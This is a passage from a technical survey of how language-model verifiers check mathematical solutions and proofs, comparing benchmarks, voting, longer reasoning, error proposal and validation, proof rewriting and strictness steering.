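A verifier that re-solves the question can even do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct solution. It also accepts half of the wrong solutions, because there are only two wrong answers and the generator picks the same one as the verifier half the time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%. The verifiers did score below 50% on hard logical reasoning questions, many of which have only three or four options.

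Re-solving does not explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted so many of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. A verifier that solved every problem independently would reject a wrong solution whenever its own answer was right, so rejecting only 17% would mean it solved at most 17% of the problems. But Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% of a fairly hard group, the problems on which 20% to 30% of all attempts succeeded. The selected problems may have been harder still, but it seems more likely that a fluent, consistent argument convinced the verifier of the wrong answer. Telling it to solve the problem first did not remove the decline.

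### Does a better solver make a better verifier?

Averaged over all problems, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the share of problems it could solve. The correlation was strongest, above 0.9, on problems of medium difficulty, where 40% to 50% of all attempts succeeded. On hard mathematics problems, where 10% to 30% of attempts succeeded, balanced accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at about 0.65. On problems where 20% to 30% of attempts succeeded, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as verifiers.

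Solving ability also fails to predict verification accuracy on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of these problems, but their accuracies as verifiers differed by about 0.1. A model can solve a problem correctly and still miss a subtle mistake in another solution.

These results suggest that solving ability matters more than the number of parameters, since the 32B model in these comparisons is newer than the 72B model and solves more problems. Reasoning might therefore partly substitute for size, because it raises the share of problems that a small model can solve. It may not help on hard problems, though, where verification levels off. If better solvers are no better at checking these problems, a small verifier that solves more of them by reasoning may not check them any better.

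### When both verifiers fail

Zhou and colleagues also asked when a weak verifier could replace a strong one. They used either Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-4o to discard solutions it judged wrong, then measured how many of the remaining solutions were correct. The gap between the two verifiers narrowed on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones, and whenever the generator was strong.

An invented example shows why this is not good news. Suppose both verifiers accept 90% of correct solutions.

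| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are correct | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong solutions the small verifier rejects | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong solutions the large verifier rejects | 80% | 20% |
| Correct after filtering by the small verifier | 73% | 90% |
| Correct after filtering by the large verifier | 87% | 91% |

The large verifier adds 14 percentage points over the small one with the weak generator, but only one point with the strong generator. That gap is small because both verifiers do badly with the strong generator, so it doesn't show that the small one is an adequate replacement. The small verifier is useless there because it accepts 90% of all solutions, and the large one is hardly better. Both accept at least 70% of the strong generator's wrong solutions.

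In the experiment, the verifiers also performed similarly where neither helped much. On easy and hard problems, and with strong generators, filtering with either verifier raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 points. In logical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the strongest generator's wrong answers than GPT-4o did, but both rejected fewer than half. Similar performance in these cases doesn't show that the small verifier can replace the larger one, because both do poorly. In terms of the recovery rate, few gap errors are left for reasoning to recover, because the larger verifier also misses most errors.

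Verification helped weaker generators much more than stronger ones. On 181 math problems of moderate difficulty, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

### What changes when the verifier reasons for longer

All of these verifiers wrote an explanation before the verdict, so the study has no direct verifiers to compare them with. The explanations were short (GPT-4o averaged 193 tokens in one test), and each verifier wrote only one per check, always choosing the most probable next token. The main results therefore provide little evidence about longer reasoning or voting.

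In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the study with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. The thinking verifiers rejected more wrong solutions on easier problems than on harder ones, whereas the ordinary verifiers had shown no clear trend. Like the ordinary verifiers, they accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and rejected fewer wrong solutions as the generator got stronger.

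The thinking verifiers' rejection rates may have declined less steeply than the ordinary verifiers' did. In the charts, they fall from high to middling, while the ordinary verifiers' rates fall from high to low. If the shading means the same thing for both, longer reasoning caught some of the strong generators' errors that shorter reasoning missed. But the appendix does not compare verifiers of different sizes, so it does not show whether the 8B model with long reasoning could replace a larger one without it.

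### Hard2Verify

The results so far concern verdicts on whole solutions. Pandit and colleagues built *Hard2Verify* from labels on individual steps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the best models available in 2025, wrote 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. The 52 annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as wrong. They took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution, and three rounds of review followed.

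The table gives results for verifiers of different sizes. The reasoning verifiers were given instructions but not specially trained for the task, and they ran at their highest reasoning setting. The step score is the harmonic mean of the two rates before it. The last column gives the same kind of score for finding the first wrong step, as in *ProcessBench*.

| Verifier | How it judges | Wrong steps rejected | Correct steps accepted | Step score | First-error score |
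|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | direct | 28.0 | 87.1 | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | direct | 48.4 | 80.0 | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | direct | 22.1 | 89.5 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 37.6 | 93.0 | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 36.8 | 94.2 | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 36.0 | 91.9 | 51.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 47.7 | 97.4 | 64.0 | 50.8 |
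| gpt-oss-20B | reasoning | 57.3 | 93.1 | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | reasoning | 61.7 | 94.5 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 78.7 | 94.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 |

The direct 72B verifier scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 on the same task here. Qwen3-8B beats it by 18 points at labeling steps, rejecting more of the wrong steps and accepting more of the correct ones, but trails it by 3 points at finding first errors. UniversalPRM-7B, a direct verifier, is better than Qwen3-8B at labeling steps but worse at finding first errors.

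The two scores can disagree because *Hard2Verify* counts every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. The published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error, so only 158 of the 780 wrong steps can be first errors. The step score therefore depends heavily on how a verifier treats the steps after an error. (The direct verifiers' percentages fit a set of at most 100 solutions, so they may not have judged the same ones as the others.)

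How a verifier reports its verdict also affects its score. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a label on every step and took the first "no" as the location of the error, gpt-oss-20B's first-error score rose from 45.3 to 57.8, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 34.3 to 29.1. With either format, the 20B reasoning verifier beats the direct 72B verifier at checking the work of much stronger models, although the direct verifier is a weak baseline here.

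Nearly all of the weaker verifiers failed by accepting almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, accepted 98% of correct steps but rejected only 10% of wrong ones. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators, were the easiest to catch, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result for whole solutions.

The missed errors are often gaps in an argument. The verifier Seed-OSS, a 36B model from ByteDance, accepted Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim that two polynomials were identical, although the solution had shown only that they agreed at a single point. Seed-OSS also accepted a solution in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Redoing the written calculations would not expose either mistake, because both solutions are missing part of the argument.

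Pandit and colleagues take some comfort from a comparison between solving and checking. On most problems, each of the three generators judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the generators they check. But a verifier that accepted every step would already be right about exactly the share of steps that are correct. In general,

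share judged correctly − share written correctly = (wrong steps rejected − correct steps rejected) / all steps.

The comparison therefore shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. The models were also checking their own work, not a stronger model's.

### How far does longer reasoning extend a small verifier's reach?

The best evidence in favour comes from the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released together and which have adjustable reasoning effort. Pandit and colleagues report these step scores:

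| | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 | 11.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 | 13.2 |

The smaller model at high effort scores more than 9 points higher than the larger one at low effort when checking proofs written by models much stronger than either. Both verifiers are mixtures of experts, so they differ less in computation per token than their names suggest. Still, this result comes close to showing directly that longer reasoning can make up for smaller size on difficult work.

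Training can further extend what a small verifier is able to check. After its longer training run on Lean labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' 4B verifier came within 2 points of Claude Opus 5 on *Hard2Verify*, although a 4B model could hardly have written most of the proofs in that benchmark.

However, longer reasoning helped the larger gpt-oss model at least as much as the smaller one, and the gap between them grew from 1.8 points at low effort to 3.7 at high effort. Even at high effort, the smaller 20B model accepted 43% of the wrong steps, about twice the share for GPT-5. Someone who can run the larger model for longer has no accuracy-based reason to prefer the smaller one.

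Voting raised the score much less than longer reasoning did. Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 low-effort chains from gpt-oss-20B and took majority votes over 4 to 16 of them. Voting hardly improved on a single chain's score, which stayed well below the high-effort score. They argue that checking steps is a sequential task, so several low-effort judgements cannot replace a careful one. The chains could also be making the same errors, which voting would not correct.

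*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* shows what voting does change. It tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on the first-error task, with these results:

| Verifier | First errors found | Correct solutions accepted | F1 | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one chain | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B, four votes | 18.7% | 88.9% | 30.7 | 274 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight votes | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 | 545 |
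| Qwen3-14B, one chain | 18.5% | 85.4% | 30.4 | 111 |

The 8B model with eight votes has a higher F1 score than the 14B model, but it uses about five times as much computation, and nearly all of its gain comes from accepting more correct solutions. Both models find less than a fifth of the first errors. The result mostly reflects the shared failure that Zhou and colleagues found on whole solutions, although the F1 scores alone would suggest that the smaller model can substitute for the larger one.

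A small model may be able to find at least some of the errors. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each *Hard2Verify* solution and rejected a step if any run marked it wrong. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps but raised more false alarms, which they reduced by rewriting the proofs before checking them. So a minority of a model's runs may find an error that a majority vote would discard.

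### Harder proofs and newer models

Top scores on *Hard2Verify* have barely moved in a year. Wang and colleagues measured 85.3 for GPT-5.4 with the original instructions, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 in 2025. With their own instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, and GLM-5.2, the best single open model they tested, scored 69.4. Top scores may have stalled near 85 because the remaining errors are very hard to find, or because the strongest models and the annotators disagree about how much justification a step needs.

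A group of weaker models can also beat a stronger one. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120B judge each solution and then reach a joint verdict, either by debating or by having a model merge their findings. Each copy alone did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the joint verdict beat all three, by up to 12 points. The group cost 8% to 16% as much to run as Opus. GPT-5.4 would still have scored higher.

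Verifiers differ more in performance on university-level proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 proofs by leading models on undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, with verdicts from expert mathematicians. The last column counts a rejection only if the verifier also gave a sound reason for it.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for a sound reason |
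|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |

All of these models ran at their highest reasoning effort, so reasoning at length was not enough for the two smaller open models to catch most of the errors. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model and the second-best in the same study at writing undergraduate proofs, rejected slightly fewer invalid proofs than the 35B model. It seems to apply a laxer standard. The verifiers that rejected the most invalid proofs also rejected more than a fifth of the valid ones.

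Kong and colleagues then trained the 35B model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for matching the experts' analysis as well as their verdict. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run did. On a held-out set of advanced proofs, it reached a balanced F1 of 82.1 and beat GPT-5.5, a much stronger prover, by a wide margin. Part of that advantage may come from familiarity with the benchmark's problems, since the training proofs addressed the same ones. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning, because the verifier had expert training and a strict rule for combining its verdicts.

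## How should extra verifier compute be spent?

Once a developer has chosen a verifier, they can use extra compute in several ways. The verifier can recheck the same solution, or check it several times from scratch and take a vote. It can also write programs and read their output. The developer can also change the task, such as by asking about one suspected error at a time instead of a whole proof. These options correct different kinds of mistake, and researchers have tried some of them only on large models.

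### Checking again or voting

Khalifa and colleagues made ThinkPRM reason for longer by adding a prompt each time it finished, first "Let me double check", then "Let's verify again", then "Did I miss something?". They varied the wording because reusing a prompt made the model repeat its previous round. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions from *ProcessBench*, ThinkPRM kept improving as it used more tokens, while the same model without fine-tuning got worse after 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM beat the untuned model by 7.2 points at the same token budget and a direct 14B verifier by 15 points. If the sample resembles the full subset, only about 50 of the 200 solutions are correct, which gives each score a standard error of three or four points. The 15-point lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the 7.2-point lead could be partly luck.

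A simple model shows how the same prompts can help one verifier and harm another. Suppose that each new check corrects a wrong verdict with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If accuracy was p before the check, then

accuracy after the check = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If each round corrects a fraction a of wrong verdicts and reverses a fraction b of correct ones, accuracy approaches a/(a + b) after many rounds, wherever it started. With a = 20% and b = 5%, the limit is 80%, so a verifier that starts at 70% rises to 72.5% after one round, while one that starts at 85% falls to about 84%. Fine-tuning may have helped ThinkPRM by making it less likely to abandon a correct verdict, although the untuned model may also have declined because it got stuck in loops.

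Khalifa and colleagues also compared re-checking with voting at equal token budgets. ThinkPRM either checked each solution two or four times in one chain, or wrote two or four separate chains and averaged their scores. The two methods did about equally well at best-of-N, though voting was slightly better in some cases. Voting is therefore the better default on such problems, because separate chains can run in parallel, while each re-check can start only after the previous one finishes.

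Harder proofs seem to favor longer reasoning. On *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-20B gained much more from higher reasoning effort than from voting. This is consistent with the ThinkPRM result, because a prompt to check again adds text after the model has reached a verdict, whereas higher effort makes the model reason longer before reaching one.

### Written analysis, code, or both

For each step, GenPRM can write an analysis, a program that tests the step, or both. Zhao and colleagues measured what each part contributes. The table shows *ProcessBench* F1 for the 7B model with eight votes.

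| Written before each verdict | Program run? | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Program | no | 67.0 | 70.8 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| Program | yes | 70.6 | 76.6 | 67.3 | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| Analysis | | 76.4 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| Analysis and program | no | 81.0 | 85.1 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Analysis and program | yes | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

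(The two rows with a program alone come from one model, and so do the last two rows. Whether to run the program is a choice made when the verifier is in use.)

Programs alone add 9.6 points and analysis alone adds 18.8, but the two together add only 20.5, so analysis must expose most of the errors that programs expose. Running the program adds 5.4 points when the verifier writes nothing else, but only 0.6 when it also writes an analysis, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Writing a program without running it still adds 4.2 points, perhaps because it forces the model to set out the calculation.

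The benefit of code also varies between subsets. The full method scores 4.6 points higher than analysis alone on grade-school problems and 2.1 points lower on OlympiadBench. Chance could explain the loss, but olympiad proofs contain many claims that a short program cannot test.

A program can also confirm a faulty step. In the pen problem, the faulty step wrongly adds the discount, calculating 24 + 6 = 30. The sum is correct, so a program that repeats it finds no error.

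*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by combining program checks with narrower questions for a language model. It translates a solution into a small formal language in which each step lists the earlier results it uses. A program then checks the calculations, the order of the steps, and any constraints from the problem that it can evaluate. The language model judges only what is left, one inference at a time. In the pen problem, a constraint that Ana pays no more than the list price would catch the error.

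A model that has already read a faulty solution might leave out the constraint that the solution violates, so Zhong and colleagues have a model extract the constraints from the problem before any model translates the solution. With strong open models, they report better accuracy on competition mathematics, robot planning and questions about family relationships. They measured the accuracy of answers after the system had repaired the solutions, so the results don't show how accurate the verdicts were.

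### Asking about one suspected error at a time

A majority vote discards an objection that only one chain raises, even if the objection is right. In the earlier example, where one chain in 20 finds the flaw in a step, at least one of nine chains finds it 37% of the time. If a second stage examined the lone objection and confirmed it 90% of the time, the system would reject the step in 33% of cases.

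Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind, called OSVerify, in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.

1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again unless it is already very simple. Counting the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, a proposer reads the whole solution but concentrates on that piece. It lists possible errors and explains why each would invalidate the solution.
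3. A validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or substantial, and repeats this judgement 16 times.
4. The solution's rejection score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error receives. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The score uses the largest share because one substantial error invalidates a proof. The proposer can make many mistakes, since the validator should reject them.

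Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement by area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

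The two figures do not describe the same items. The first concerns solutions and the second concerns claims about solutions, so 0.90 is not the accuracy of the whole system. If the proposer misses the real error, a perfect validator cannot find it. A fairer comparison is the share of flawed solutions that each method rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones:

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
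|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini, 16 votes on the whole solution | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

(Putnam100 contains solutions to university competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains the research-level proofs.)

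Nie and colleagues chose this measure because valid proofs of hard problems are rare and experts have little time to review candidates. If a share p of the candidates are valid, the number that an expert must read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. With p = 1% and a TPR of 95%, the FirstProof-Eval figures for gpt-oss-120b give about 68 proofs per valid one with voting and 45 with OSVerify.

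The test sets are small. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows the verifier to reject only one. Nie and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring. In a separate test, they set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, as a user would have to. With a target of at most 5% false rejections, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no solutions. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16, so even a threshold requiring unanimous rejection would have rejected them.

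Increasing the number of votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 barely changed gpt-oss-120b's performance on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval. OSVerify also uses a lot of compute, about 187,000 tokens per *Hard2Verify* solution, with roughly half spent on validation. But when both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 solution, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of flawed solutions, while voting rejected 41.4%.

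Within OSVerify, splitting the solution twice gives most of the benefit of splitting it further. Extra validation votes help most when false rejections are least acceptable. When the system was not allowed to reject any valid proofs on FirstProof-Eval, going from 10 to 30 votes with gpt-oss-120b increased the share of flawed proofs rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%. When it was allowed to reject 10% of valid proofs, a few votes were usually enough.

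### Rewriting the proof before checking it

Pseudo-formalization, a method from Barkallah and colleagues, changes the proof instead of the question. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules in ordinary mathematical English. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and lists the other modules it relies on. These references must not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments.

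The same model then checks each module separately, assuming that the other modules that module relies on are correct. A final call collects the reported errors and decides which ones matter, according to a standard the user describes in words. The whole procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

For example, one solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero members of S had the same sign, which does not follow, since S could be {3, −5}. A reader of the original proof has to remember exactly what the earlier proposition established, whereas the rewritten version lists the proposition among the lemma's premises, directly beside the argument that misuses it.

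The method therefore spends its computation on many short checks. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if the modules are short and rely on few others, a transformer of fixed size can check each one with a context length that does not depend on the length of the proof. The total work still grows with the proof. Short checks are expected to help because language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, an effect called "context rot".

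With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on *Hard2Verify*, rewriting reduced false alarms per proof by 28% and caught about the same share of wrong steps. The gains were broader on longer work. In 100 mathematics papers collected by Barkallah and colleagues, each with an error its authors later corrected, rewriting found more of the errors and produced fewer unmatched reports. With or without rewriting, eight runs still missed roughly 40% of the errors. On 16 expert-refereed research proofs containing 24 errors, one run of GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with rewriting and 54% without, a difference of about three errors.

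Rewriting helped even when a single call judged the whole rewritten proof, so part of the benefit comes from stating premises explicitly. Checking the steps one by one without rewriting them did worse than the full method. This suggests that cutting a proof into pieces and sending each to a small model isn't enough.

Rewriting is risky because the model may change the proof, either by repairing an error without flagging it or by introducing a new one. Barkallah and colleagues add an optional stage that compares the original and rewritten proofs and corrects differences, but the same model does both the rewriting and the comparison.

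OSVerify can use pseudo-formalization as its proposer. Nie and colleagues had a validator check the errors that pseudo-formalization reported on *Hard2Verify*. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, this raised the share of flawed solutions rejected from 89.6% to 94.4%.

### Pooling different verifiers

Chains from one model tend to share mistakes, so another option is to spend the computation on several different verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) combines many imperfect verifiers and weights each by its estimated accuracy.

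When verifiers differ in accuracy, pooling their votes works better if the votes are weighted. If one verifier is right 80% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes, a simple majority of the five is right only 75% of the time, which is worse than the best verifier alone. The ideal weight for a verifier with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for the strong verifier and 0.41 for each weak one. With these weights, the weak verifiers overrule the strong one only when all four disagree with it, and accuracy rises to 80.5%. The four extra verifiers add only half a percentage point, so pooling needs either many independent verifiers or good ones to help much.

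It is possible to estimate these accuracies without labels. If verifiers i and j make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on correct and flawed work, then

2 × (agreement rate of i and j) − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three verifiers give three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. For example, suppose the first verifier agrees with each of the others 56% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left sides are then 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.12 × 0.12 / 0.04 = 0.36. If all three do better than chance, the first verifier is right 80% of the time and the others 60%.

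The method fails if the verifiers make the same mistakes, because it counts their agreement as accuracy. Models from one family, or models that learned from the same teacher, are likely to make the same mistakes.

Another way to pool, which takes less compute, is to use one model with several different prompts. Nie and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Naik and colleagues in which such ensembles improved proof verification by smaller models.

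### How long verifications go wrong

Extra tokens help only if the verifier uses them to check the solution. In one published case, QwQ-32B-Preview was given a solution to check for a problem about the function f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). After a few lines it wrote "No! The problem says" followed by a garbled version of the formula, and repeated that sentence until the output broke off.

In another case, the 14B model that was later fine-tuned into ThinkPRM found a wrong step in a solution about a continued fraction and wrote that everything after it was flawed. It then tried to calculate the fraction itself. Algebra gave it the correct value, √2, but a faulty numerical estimate gave about 2.414, and it kept trying to reconcile the two. It already had enough information for a verdict, but it used its remaining tokens on solving the problem, which it had not been asked to do.

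A long chain can be a sign of error. The untuned 14B model's accurate chains were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones ran to between 7,000 and 8,000, close to the limit of 8,192. Solutions that are hard to check may cause both long chains and mistakes, so cutting chains short would not necessarily make the verdicts right, but it would leave tokens for a fresh attempt. After fine-tuning, most chains were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

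ThinkPRM tends to keep rejecting steps after it rejects one, so an early mistake can also spoil the rest of a long chain. Khalifa and colleagues suggest giving more verifier compute to harder problems, but ThinkPRM's scores are too overconfident to identify which verdicts need it.

Disagreement between chains is a better guide, though chains can agree on a wrong answer. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang and colleagues compared ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of a set of professional tasks. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. The rates could be quite different for verification chains, which judge solutions instead of producing them. But the unanimous rejections of valid Putnam solutions show that verifiers can also agree on a wrong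 verdict.

VeriHarness uses one process to look for evidence that settles disagreements between attempts, and another to look for evidence against the claims that all the attempts share. It chose better attempts than every rival method in the study, with both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A verifier with the same files and tools but without this procedure achieved about half the gain.

### Verifiers that accept or reject too readily

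Some verifiers accept almost anything, and others object to harmless details. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* calls this general tendency strictness. Changing it can have a large effect on a verifier's score without adding to its mathematical knowledge. For example, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and finds the error in 30% of flawed ones has an F1 of 45. If a stricter prompt changed those rates to 75% and 50%, its F1 would rise to 60.

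A developer can adjust a direct verifier's strictness by moving the threshold, but this has little effect on a reasoning verifier whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1. With voting, the developer can instead choose how many objections it takes to reject a solution. When Nie and colleagues let any one of 16 judgements by gpt-oss-120b reject a Putnam solution, they discarded more than 10% of the valid solutions. When they required all 16 to object, they rejected only 19.7% of the flawed ones, about half as many as with the best threshold. However, controlling strictness this way requires many chains.

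*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* adjusts it within a single chain. The researchers had a model verify each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions that the model had sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. For each chain, they recorded the model's internal values at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step, and then calculated

strictness direction = (average before correct rejections) − (average before false acceptances).

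Adding this vector to the model's internal values at paragraph breaks makes the model stricter, and adding a similar vector from correct solutions makes it more lenient. Neither change requires extra tokens.

Applying the stricter setting everywhere finds more errors but also rejects more correct solutions. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a small classifier to predict from the model's internal values whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer pushes the model towards leniency if the classifier predicts a correct solution and towards strictness if it predicts an incorrect one. It does this only at paragraph breaks where the model is leaning in the opposite direction to the push.

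On *ProcessBench*, VerifySteer with Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.7 points higher than voting and used a quarter of the computation. On *Hard2Verify*, VerifySteer with Qwen3-8B scored 2.2 points higher than voting and used a seventh of the computation. VerifySteer also improved a 20B model already specially trained as a verifier.

These are the best returns on computation of any option here, but the method has limits. The classifier is in effect a small direct verifier, so part of the gain probably comes from combining two verifiers. The method needs about 11,000 labelled solutions and access to the model's internal values, which commercial services do not usually give. It also cannot supply ability the model lacks. On *Hard2Verify*, Qwen3-8B improves by 2.2 points over eight votes but reaches only about 33, so it still fails on most of the benchmark.

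### Which options work with small verifiers?

The table lists the smallest verifier for which there is a result on each option.

| Use of computation | Smallest verifier tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | GenPRM-1.5B | 6.1 points on *ProcessBench* from eight votes |
| Adjusting strictness | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 points more than voting on *ProcessBench* |
| Written analysis and code | GenPRM-7B | 20.5 points more than a direct verifier, with eight votes |
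| Checking again | ThinkPRM-14B | 7.2 points more than the untuned model |
| Proposing and validating errors | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-5-mini | 17 to 22 points more flawed research proofs rejected |
| Pseudo-formalization | GPT-5.4 nano | more known errors found at similar precision in 35 papers |

OpenAI has not published the sizes of gpt-5-mini or GPT-5.4 nano. But the gain from pseudo-formalization appeared with the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5.4, which is a hopeful sign for smaller models.

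The case for restructuring with a small verifier is that each call becomes shorter and narrower. Confirming that a particular lemma assumes too much should take less skill than finding the gap in a ten-page proof. On the other hand, some model still has to find the gap or rewrite the proof faithfully, and a small one may be unable to do either. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

flawed solutions rejected ≈ (share in which the proposer names a real error) × (share of those that the validator confirms).

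If a large proposer names a real error in 85% of flawed solutions and the validator confirms 95% of those errors, the system rejects 81% of flawed solutions. If a small proposer names a real error in only 40%, the system cannot reject more than about 40%, however many times the validator votes. Nie and colleagues ran into this limit even with gpt-oss-120b. Training the validator did not improve results on *Hard2Verify* because it was already confirming nearly every real error the proposer found.

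A small model might do better in only one of the two roles, either validating errors that a larger model proposes or using little compute to propose many errors for a larger model to validate. Running the same experiment with 4B, 8B and 32B models in each role would show which arrangement works.

The tested options for a verifier of about 7B parameters are training it to write an analysis, letting it finish a full chain of reasoning, averaging four to eight chains, and correcting its strictness. Code is worth adding when steps contain calculations that a program can check. A developer with a model the size of gpt-oss-120b has good reason to stop at a modest number of votes and use the remaining compute to propose specific errors and check whether they are real.
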